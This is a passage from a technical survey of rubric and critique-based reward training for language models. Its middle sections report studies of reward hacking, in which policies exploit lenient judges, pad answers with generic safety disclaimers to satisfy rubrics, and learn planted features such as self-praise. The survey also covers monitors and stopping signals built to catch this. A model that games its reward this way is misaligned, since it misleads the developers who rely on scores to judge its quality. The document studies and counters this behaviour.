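Here r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward is the response's rank among the base model's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the best response over the worst by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. About 63% of the new policy's responses then come from the top-scoring tenth of the base model's responses.

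Errors at the bottom of the ranking therefore have almost no effect. With a perfect ranking and β = 0.1, a response from the new policy beats one from the base model 90.0% of the time. If the rubric ranks the worse half of responses in reverse order, the win rate is still 89.8%. If it reverses the better half, the win rate drops to 59.5%, where 50% would mean no improvement. Weakening the penalty in this last case gives a simple model of reward hacking, in which the win rate first rises to about 63%, then falls towards 50% as the policy settles on average responses.

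The theorem assumes that a response's score depends only on its true quality. Real judges can give equally good responses different scores, for instance because one is longer, so the theorem doesn't predict how large the damage will be in practice.

To make rubrics better at telling strong responses apart, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 two strong responses and asked it to turn their differences into criteria. For one medical question, two responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. They then used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base and compared its replies with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. On health questions, the trained model won 21.7% of comparisons using the initial rubrics, 22.4% using rubrics refined once with good responses, and 26.5% using rubrics refined once with excellent ones. Refining the rubrics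 four times with varied, excellent responses raised this to 34.4% and delayed the decline in performance that came with long training.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which avoids a mismatch between rubric and judge but may make the method look better than it is. Scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. Even so, the refined rubrics gave GPT-4.1's preferred response the higher score in only 47.9% of pairs of strong responses, up from 40.3%, counting ties as errors.

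### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric written before training can't cover every mistake or strength that the policy later develops. Rezaei and colleagues therefore add criteria during training. For each prompt, a language model compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier one, lists differences the rubric doesn't cover, and writes criteria for them. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones.

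If true quality is itself a weighted sum, the error in the average update is provably at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding the right criteria tightens this bound, but the language model may not find them.

In the experiments, replacing fixed human-written rubrics with changing ones raised the score on expert questions from 39.2 to 41.5. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose more, from 46.4% to 55.0%, but only from 28.0% to 30.4% after a correction for response length. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from the benchmark's bias toward long answers.

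*DR Tulu* uses rubrics as rewards to train a model that searches the web and writes research reports. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes criteria for each question from search results, and these criteria stay in use throughout. At each training step, GPT-4.1 also reads the policy's latest reports and adds criteria for new strengths and faults, such as copying sources word for word.

To limit the amount of grading, the trainer drops any added criterion on which all reports get the same mark, since it has no effect on GRPO's advantages. Of the rest, it keeps those whose marks vary most. Yes-or-no marks vary most when half the reports meet the criterion.

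Changing the rubrics added up to 2 points to the average over several benchmarks, and the gain grew as training went on. Changing the criteria also changes what the policy is trained towards, so scores from different stages may not be comparable. *AMARIS* (2026) handles this by keeping one set of criteria fixed while a second set changes.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI said in 2024 that it had used rule-based rewards in safety training since GPT-4. The *DR Tulu* report describes a recent model in far more detail. The Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and their partners released the model with its data, rubrics and training code. They first trained Qwen3-8B on 16,000 examples from GPT-5, which raised its average score on four research benchmarks from 31.9 to 53.9. Reinforcement learning with rubrics on about 9,000 prompts then raised the average to 65.6, close to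 the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research.

Copying a stronger judge doesn't explain most of this second gain. When Shao and colleagues used the untrained Qwen3-8B to write and mark the rubrics, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when GPT models did both. They also report that a higher reward during training did not always mean better benchmark results.

Zhang and colleagues cite the 2025 report on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as another use of rubrics. Kimi K2 critiques its own responses and decides how to weigh the criteria instead of using a fixed sum. Neither report shows how much the largest commercial models rely on rubrics. Much of the published evidence comes from Scale AI, which sells training data and employed most of the researchers behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, *Online Rubrics Elicitation* and *Chasing the Tail*.

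### A target that people can read

A rubric is a page of text, so a doctor or a teacher can check it and propose changes before training starts. They can't check a reward model this way, because nobody can tell what it rewards by reading its billions of weights.

The sample rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* contain errors that a careful reader can find. One science question asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbling of "emulsifiers". The rubric repeats the word and gives 4 of its 24 points for explaining what they do. A medical rubric lists as a pitfall that the response "does not mention the risks" of overcorrecting a patient's blood acidity. Gunjal and colleagues give pitfalls a positive weight in their weighted formula because they assume that each one describes good behaviour. With this wording, the formula would reward a response for leaving out the risks.

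In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, rubrics that people had revised were generally stricter than those straight from a language model, mainly because the revisers tightened vague or lenient criteria.

People who find it hard to put numbers on their priorities can choose between responses instead. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests this method with the recorded choices of 80 evaluators. Each choice limits the possible weights. Someone who prefers Reply A in the burn example must care more about the ice and the blisters together than about when to see a doctor. If no set of weights fits all of a person's choices, no weighted sum of those criteria can represent that person's judgment.

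The number of criteria limits how much of this checking people can do. The medical rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* contain about 155,000 criteria, and reading them at ten seconds each would take about 430 hours. People who read only a sample would find common errors but miss most rare ones. Rubrics that change at every step are even harder to check, because the policy has already trained on a new criterion by the time anyone reads it. People also can't tell from reading a rubric how the judge applies it. When the judge gives one rating for the whole list, as in the most successful version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, people can edit the criteria but can't see how much each one counted.

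## How models exploit rubrics and their judges

Rubric rewards can fail in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters. In the burn example, a judge makes the first mistake if it accepts "treat the burn promptly" as advice to cool it under running water. A better judge can fix that problem, but it can't fix an incomplete rubric. A reply that meets every criterion but also recommends butter still gets full marks, because no criterion mentions butter.

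Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two failures separately.

### Measuring false credit

The researchers, all at Scale AI, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. They did one run in each domain with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics but had no part in training. Any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's therefore comes from the judging, not the rubric.

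On responses from the untrained model, the weak judge disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria, compared with 8% for the strong judge. The weak judge was mostly too lenient. In science, it wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of its judgments and wrongly refused it in 4.4%. Errors that are mostly in one direction don't average out over more judgments, and a policy can learn to write responses that trigger them.

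To track this, Mahmoud and colleagues define the *exploitation rate*:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not do so 25 training steps earlier. If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel members reject the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%.

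| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise because genuine gains shrink, even if false credit doesn't increase. If a policy first gains six criteria genuinely and four falsely, and later gains two genuinely and four falsely, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. The panel's scores show that genuine gains did run out. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

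Results on HealthBench, which was scored by a different grader, were similar. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 by the end of training. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion weights, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

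### Three recurring mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four main runs. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence describing the logical form of each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The examples below are invented.

| The judge's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks the reply to say to cool and cover the burn. The reply mentions only cooling. |
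| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks why ice is harmful. The reply says only to avoid ice. |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for 20 minutes under running water. The reply says to keep the burn cool. |

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. Judges gave credit for compound criteria that were only partly met, even though their instructions required every part to be met. The similar proportions suggest that different judges have the same difficulties in checking a rubric. They may also reflect the method, since one model described all the mistakes and was instructed to leave out the subject matter.

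The panel can be wrong too. The researchers compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgments per domain, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The panel members scored 79 to 81, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong judge scored 80 in both, about the same as the panel members, so some of its 15–21% exploitation rate may come from the panel's strictness rather than from hacking.

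The contrast between the weak and strong judges is more reliable, because the same panel graded both. But the study had only one training run per configuration, so it can't show how much the results would vary by chance.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

To test for the second failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to 500 prompts from the base model and from the medical model trained with the strong judge. The three models on the judging panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model's on 78.4% when they judged without one.

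| Rating without a rubric, from 1 to 7 | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the criteria mostly reward what a response includes. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as three symptoms of a disease, and only 8.6% was for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented rule. It is much easier to list the facts that should appear in an answer than all the ways it could mislead.

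Over training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the rise added 13.4 points to the total score and the fall subtracted 0.2. Even if the model had ended up failing every absence criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points, leaving a net gain of 9 points.

Because the model had so little reward to lose by writing more, its average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It improved most on criteria for safety disclaimers, meeting 60.4% of them, up from 25.6%. A model can meet many of these by adding the same sentence to every answer.

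The evidence for this explanation is correlational. For a given prompt, response length correlated with the number of presence criteria met (0.53), but not with the number of absence criteria met. Nobody tested the explanation by retraining the model with a more balanced rubric. On HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. That fits the explanation, but the HealthBench prompts and rubrics also differ in other ways.

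The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either, because their instructions told them to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Their scale for factual correctness also counts errors, with 7 for none and 1 for five or more, so a longer answer with the same error rate gets a lower rating. Meeting more presence criteria went with a higher number of false claims but not a higher share, so the model may have made more claims without becoming less careful. A patient would still read more false statements in the longer answer.

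A stronger judge helped here too, but didn't solve the problem. In medicine, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Judges without a rubric still preferred the base model in all four runs.

### Planting a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a test environment called CHERRL, which adds a known bias to an ordinary rubric judge:

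reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the response contains the planted feature

Wang and colleagues added a bonus of 0.5 to the rubric score when a response contained a particular feature. A response that scored 0.6 on the rubric and had the feature therefore got 1.1, which beat a response that scored 1.0 without it. The features were certain words, a warm closing phrase, a three-part format, and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one for health questions. They recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the two diverged.

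Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. It began once the gap between the total reward and the rubric score had grown and the feature had become common among the best-scoring responses.

| Prompts | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
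| Health | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps, before hacking began. If 20% of good responses and 11% of poor ones contain it, the odds are 0.25 and 0.124, so the ratio is about 2. On each set of prompts, hacking began sooner when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that if a feature tends to appear in good answers, training on the rubric reinforces it, making the feature more common before the policy starts to exploit the bonus.

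There were only six runs, and the pattern doesn't hold perfectly across the two sets of prompts. The ratio also doesn't account for how often the feature appears. Two runs showed no hacking, one with the warm closing on instructions and the other with the three-part format on health questions. Wang and colleagues think this is because the features were rare in those runs.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) supports the idea that a policy is more likely to learn to exploit a loophole if it produces the trick often. In one of its checks, a judge of maths answers accepted any answer that lacked the usual box around the result. One policy started exploiting this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the loophole. Training can't reinforce a trick the model hardly ever produces, just as it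 can't reinforce a correct solution the model never writes.

After that, a trick seems to spread faster if the model can perform it easily. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words in 100% of trials, the warm closing in 99%, the self-praise in 95% and the three-part format in 66%. The three-part format also spread most slowly in training, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

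The planted biases damaged the skills that training was meant to improve. On a test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias and 23.7 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On HealthBench, the scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. Some of the models that exploited the biases lost little or nothing on Arena-Hard, where another language model compares responses. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge has some of the same biases.

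They also built an agent that reads training logs to find where hacking began. The agent had access to the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Across the six runs, its best version was off by an average of 20 steps, compared with 33 to 70 for general coding agents. Two simpler monitors, which judged fixed samples one step at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The comparison includes only runs in which hacking happened, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

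### Knowing when to stop

A trainer who could spot the peak in real quality could stop there. Running a panel of expensive judges throughout training would find it, but Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*. At each checkpoint, the policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt. The trainer then calculates how probable the policy finds those responses with the rubric and without it:

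gap = average per token of (log probability without the rubric − log probability with it)

If the typical token has a probability of 60% with the rubric and 45% without, the gap is ln(0.45/0.60), or −0.29. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write what it would write if it could see the rubric. The policy has plenty to learn, since the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, while the best score without seeing it, after training with the weak judge, was about 0.38.

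In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's score did not show when the panel's score had peaked. Using the gap to decide when to stop would have been slightly better than stopping when the weak judge's score peaked. Across three sizes of medical policy, it would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81%.

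The gap also doesn't reveal what the rubric omits, because it measures progress towards meeting the rubric's criteria. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end, even though judges without a rubric preferred the base model.

### Changing the rubric at every step

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them, and the method needs no extra calls to the judge.

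The method adds noise to the rewards. Before GRPO standardises the advantages, dropping a share f of the criteria multiplies a response's average advantage by 1 − f and gives it a variance of

f × (1 − f) × sum of (weight × lead on the criterion)²

A response's lead on a criterion is its mark minus the group's average mark. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 10 points in total, one with all 10 on a single criterion and the other with 1 point on each of ten criteria. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both keep an average lead of 5 points. The first response's lead typically differs from that average by 5 points, and the second's by only 1.6, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a much less steady reward than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that it explains their results.

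They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested them every 20 steps on other benchmarks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. These are the stronger judge's scores for the model with 8 billion weights on science questions:

| Criteria dropped | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 | Fall from the peak by step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 21.5 points |
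| About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 18.0 points |
| About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 16.4 points |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have beaten the late average of either dropout run by about 10 points. On medical questions, dropping half the criteria raised the late average from 28.2% to 30.1%, but dropping 60% lowered it to 27.7%. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most also lowered it, to 27.0%.

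Most configurations were run only once, though results can vary between runs. For the model with 4 billion weights on medical questions, dropping half the criteria gave a late average of 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another. The average was 23.2% without dropout, so only the first run showed a gain. The 7-point gain on science questions is larger than this 3-point difference between runs, but most of the other gains are not.

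Dropping near-duplicate criteria together, so that a remaining copy can't keep rewarding the same trick, raised the late averages by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons. The largest gain comes from the same medical setting, where comparing the two earlier runs instead gives a loss of 1.1 points. Neither version of dropout can add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

### Attacking the rubric before training

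Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find omissions in a rubric before a policy can exploit them. In their method, RubricArmor, a language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. For a question about the capital of France, such an answer might name Paris but place it in Asia. The model is then prompted to judge whether the flaw is serious and, if it is, prompted again to rewrite the rubric to catch it. The method keeps the new rubric only if the flawed answer now loses points and a final review approves the change. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

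On nine sets of response pairs where the better response was known, the repaired rubrics picked it 77.1% of the time. Accuracy was 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*, which compares strong responses. When the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out a flawed answer, accuracy was 71.7%. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

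The rubrics also helped in training. Across three policies and five measures, RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 cases, though often by only a point or so. It led on every measure that corrects for length or formatting, which suggests that the gains didn't come from padded answers. The researchers call this indirect evidence against reward hacking. The *Rubric Dropout* experiments tracked a stronger judge's score during training, but these researchers didn't, so their results don't show whether quality would eventually have peaked and fallen.

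The same model serves as the attacker, the judge of flaws and the repairer, so an error could go uncaught in all three roles. The attacker also works on one rubric at a time, whereas a policy that learns a trick on one prompt can use it on thousands of others.

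## Learning from written critiques

A trainer can put a rubric total directly into the policy-gradient formula, but has to turn a written critique into something that changes token probabilities.

The table shows four ways to do so with a critique like the one that corrected 52 − 18 = 44 in the notebook solution.

| Method | What the trainer does | What the model must already be able to do |
|---|---|---|
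| Revise and train | Lets the model rewrite its answer with the critique in view, then trains it to write the revision without the critique | Use the critique to reach a right answer at least sometimes |
| Predict the critique | Trains the model to write the critique itself, given the question and the wrong answer | Very little, though the practice has to carry over to its answers |
| Turn it into a score | Works out a reward from the critique | Produce a good attempt now and then, as with any reward |
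| Rescore the answer | Compares the probability of each token in the answer with and without the critique in view | Connect the critique with the tokens that were wrong |

### Training on the revision

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had a language model revise its answers using written feedback, kept the better revisions, and trained the model to write them from the original prompt alone. In the notebook example, the model would learn to write the solution that ends on 23 without seeing the critique. Training on the revisions is ordinary supervised training, so a revision that is still wrong contributes nothing.

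Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, replaced the supervised training with a policy gradient. They assume that critiques are available only during training, since users want a good answer on the first try. The model writes a first attempt, reads a critique and writes a revision. The update then changes the probability of the revision given the question alone:

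change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(revision | question)

The advantage A is the revision's reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. For the four notebook answers, that average is 0.25. If critiques of the three wrong answers lead to three right revisions, each revision gets an advantage of +0.75. GRPO would compare the revisions only with each other and give all three an advantage of zero, so critiques that corrected every wrong answer would produce no update. A revision that is still wrong gets −0.25, which offers some protection against misleading critiques.

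Strictly, the formula should also weight each revision by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. This ratio is a product over all the tokens. If each of 100 tokens is 10% less likely without the critique, the weight is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Song and colleagues found that such weights made training unstable and that omitting them worked better, even though this biases the update.

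They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using critiques from Qwen3-235B, a model with nearly thirty times as many parameters. The table gives the accuracy of first attempts, made without seeing a critique.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, critique and second attempt | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
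| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

In the fourth column, the model reads the critique and tries again, and GRPO rewards both attempts. First attempts were no better than those of a model trained with GRPO without critiques, except on Binary Matrix. The critique affects only what the model writes after reading it, and nothing in the objective links it to the first attempt. A model trained this way can therefore get better at following critiques without getting better at avoiding the mistakes they describe.

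The gains from the two new methods are very large on the puzzles but only two to four points on MATH500. Song and colleagues point out that the training and test puzzles were very similar, while the training and test maths problems were less so.

They also replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was right. Training on the revisions then worked less well, so the content of the critiques mattered, not just the chance to try again. Some of that content may be knowledge the larger model had and the smaller one lacked. The experiment doesn't show what a model would gain from critics no stronger than itself.

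### Predicting the critique

Song and colleagues' other method adds a supervised target to reinforcement learning over the two attempts. The model learns to predict the critic's words from the question and its own attempt. This task doesn't require the model to write a better answer, so the gains in the last column of the table are surprising.

Their explanation is that predicting critiques and answering questions use many of the same internal features. Rewards adjust these features only when the model succeeds, which is rare at first on tasks such as Binary Matrix, while the model gets a critique after every failure. They prove that, in a simplified model early in training, critiques can shape features that rewards barely change.

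The trained model can also criticise and revise its own answers when no outside critic is available. On Knights and Knaves and MATH500, this improved its answers over the first few rounds, and then the gains levelled off.

### Right verdicts from invalid critiques

Many critics are trained as judges. A judge reads two responses, writes a critique of each, and picks the better one. The trainer rewards it for picking the response that people preferred, so a judge that picks at random earns the reward half the time.

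*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared judges' critiques with human critiques of the same responses. When the judge's verdict was right, its critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a judge with 7 billion weights. In one example, a judge compared two explanations of the causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and chose the right one for its structure, but the human critique said the other contained historical errors. Right answers to maths problems rarely came with invalid reasoning, probably because a maths answer is much harder to guess than a verdict.

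The figures for judges may be somewhat too high, because a critique can count as flawed for raising a valid point that the person left out. Even so, a judge's accuracy at picking the better response is a poor test of whether its critiques are good enough to train on.

Checking critiques directly is difficult too. On 49 hand-labelled examples, language models correctly judged whether a critique was valid 27% to 73% of the time on their own, and 73% to 94% of the time when they could compare it with a human critique.

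Wang and colleagues used this comparison to turn human critiques into a score. A judge in training gets 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if the main points of its critique overlap enough with the human's. They measure overlap with F1, which combines the share of the judge's points that match with the share of the human's points that the judge covers, and the bonus requires an F1 above 0.5. If the human critique makes two main points, a judge that makes three points and matches one gets an F1 of 0.4, and one that makes three and matches both gets 0.8. Rewarding coverage alone led to reward hacking, as one might expect when a judge can raise its score by listing every complaint it can produce.

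The bonus made two judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, more accurate than training on verdicts alone did. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers also trained a reward model to predict the score for examples without a human critique. The method uses the critiques only to calculate scores, and the judge being trained never reads them.

### Scoring the same answer twice

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, keep more of the critique's detail. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses the fact that a language model's predictions change when its prompt contains feedback. One copy of the model, the *student*, sees only the question. Another, the *self-teacher*, also sees the feedback. Training moves the student's predictions towards the self-teacher's, in four steps:

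1. The student writes an answer.
2. A program, judge or person provides feedback on it. For code, this might be an error message with the line that failed and the input that caused the failure. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, the trainer adds it as a sample solution.
3. The self-teacher reads the question and the feedback, then calculates how probable each token of the student's original answer is. It writes nothing new.
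4. The trainer compares these probabilities with the student's and updates the student.

The advantage of a token is

A = log π(token | question, feedback) − log π(token | question)

where both probabilities also depend on the answer up to that token. A token that the feedback makes less likely gets a negative advantage, and one that it makes more likely gets a positive advantage. In the notebook solution, with invented probabilities, the result might look like this:

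| Token | Without the critique | With the critique | SDPO's advantage | GRPO's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "52" in step 1 | 95% | 96% | +0.01 | −0.58 |
| "44" in step 2 | 60% | 3% | −3.00 | −0.58 |
| "34" in step 2, which the student didn't write | 30% | 90% | +1.10 | none |
| "22" in step 3 | 97% | 90% | −0.07 | −0.58 |

Unlike GRPO, SDPO applies nearly all of the penalty to the wrong subtraction and leaves the correct multiplication alone. It also raises the probability of "34", a token that isn't in the student's answer, because it calculates advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position. Under GRPO, the student would have to write "34" in some attempt before training could reinforce it.

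In an example from the paper, Qwen3-8B is asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes one, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Given that feedback, the same model assigns lower probability to the part of the code that sets the end of the range and hardly changes the probabilities for the rest.

If the model can't use a critique, its probabilities with and without the critique stay close and the update is small. A wrong critique can do more harm. If a critic claims that 52 − 18 is 24 and this raises the self-teacher's probability for 24, the update makes the model more likely to answer 24. SDPO's formula contains no reward that could correct this, whereas Song and colleagues check every revision. Hübotter and colleagues accept advantages that are biased estimates of how to raise the reward, in exchange for less noise.

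### Gains on familiar problems

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

Both the content of the feedback and the separate advantages for each token contributed to SDPO's improvement over GRPO. When the researchers averaged the advantages into one number per answer, SDPO still did better than GRPO, but not as well as the full method. Accuracy was 39.9% with only error messages and other program output as feedback, 42.6% with only sample solutions from the student's own attempts, and 48.3% with both. Adding the student's failed attempt to the self-teacher's prompt lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%, apparently because it drew the self-teacher back towards the same approach.

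SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size. The lead was small with Qwen3-0.6B, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is from an older family. The complexity results for language feedback assume a learner that interprets every message correctly, and small models often don't. With Qwen3-0.6B, a blend of the two methods' advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, worked better than SDPO alone.

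The self-teacher also needs stabilizing. Because it is a copy of the model in training, each update changes both the student and its target. Without stabilization, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Freezing the self-teacher at its starting weights gave 48.8%, letting it follow the student slowly gave 49.3%, and holding it close to its starting point gave 50.6%.

A serious limitation of the headline comparison is that training and testing used the same 131 problems. Training used half of each problem's test cases and the final test used all of them, so the comparison measures how well a model learns these particular problems. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing. The table shows changes in percentage points on the unseen problems after 200 updates, averaged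 over four runs.

| Model | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | −9.9 | +2.6 |

On the training problems, they reproduced SDPO's early lead. Qwen3-8B's accuracy with SDPO rose by 18.4 points even on test cases it hadn't trained on, so the model had learned to solve those problems rather than just pass particular tests. But the original comparison stopped at about 80 updates, and GRPO overtook SDPO on both Qwen models after about 160.

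Hübotter and colleagues did use separate questions in another set of experiments, on science and tool use. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Adhinarta and colleagues found the two methods about equal within each subject. But after training on any one of the four sciences, SDPO models lost accuracy on other subjects, while GRPO models didn't.

Adhinarta and colleagues also prove that self-distillation moves the student in exactly the direction of the policy gradient if the self-teacher raises the probability of every right answer by one common factor and lowers that of every wrong answer by another. In their measurements on Qwen3 models, SDPO's updates matched the policy gradient on unseen problems less closely than GRPO's did, and often pointed away from it. So reading the feedback shifts the model's predictions, but not reliably towards answers that are right in general.

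SDPO can help a model solve a single problem even if what the model learns doesn't generalize to others. Hübotter and colleagues applied it to individual programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, updating the model after each failed attempt. To reach a given chance of finding a solution, SDPO needed a third as many attempts as either repeated sampling or keeping the feedback in the conversation.

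### A stronger teacher or a longer prompt

SDPO adapts *on-policy distillation*, in which a stronger teacher model scores each token the student writes. The token's advantage is log π_teacher(token | question) − log π(token | question). Because the student writes the answers, it trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to, which it would get little practice with if it only copied the teacher's finished solutions.

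With a stronger teacher, the student doesn't need to understand a critique, because the teacher's probabilities already show which token to prefer. But this requires a stronger model and access to its token probabilities, which companies often don't expose. The developer of the strongest model also has no better one to learn from. In SDPO, the teacher improves along with the student, and in the coding experiment the student ended up more accurate than the self-teacher was at the start.

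Other methods store the lesson in the prompt instead of the weights. GEPA, for example, has a language model read records of past attempts and rewrite the instructions for the next ones. A reminder to borrow a ten would be a sentence in the prompt that anyone could read or delete, and the model would have to apply it each time.

Song and colleagues tested a method of this kind called Feedback Descent, which improves text by comparing versions of it. On Knights and Knaves, its accuracy was 5.5%, compared with 5.8% for the untrained model. On story writing, which a judge scored out of 10, it reached 8.25, compared with 6.83 for GRPO and 8.80 for training on revisions. This suggests that instructions help most when the model has the skill and lacks only a description of what people want.

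### Feedback that gives away the answer

The most informative feedback on a failed attempt is a full solution, which a method called On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) shows to its self-teacher. The self-teacher can then predict an answer such as "23" without working it out. The student sees only the question, so it may be unable to match a target that depends on the solution.

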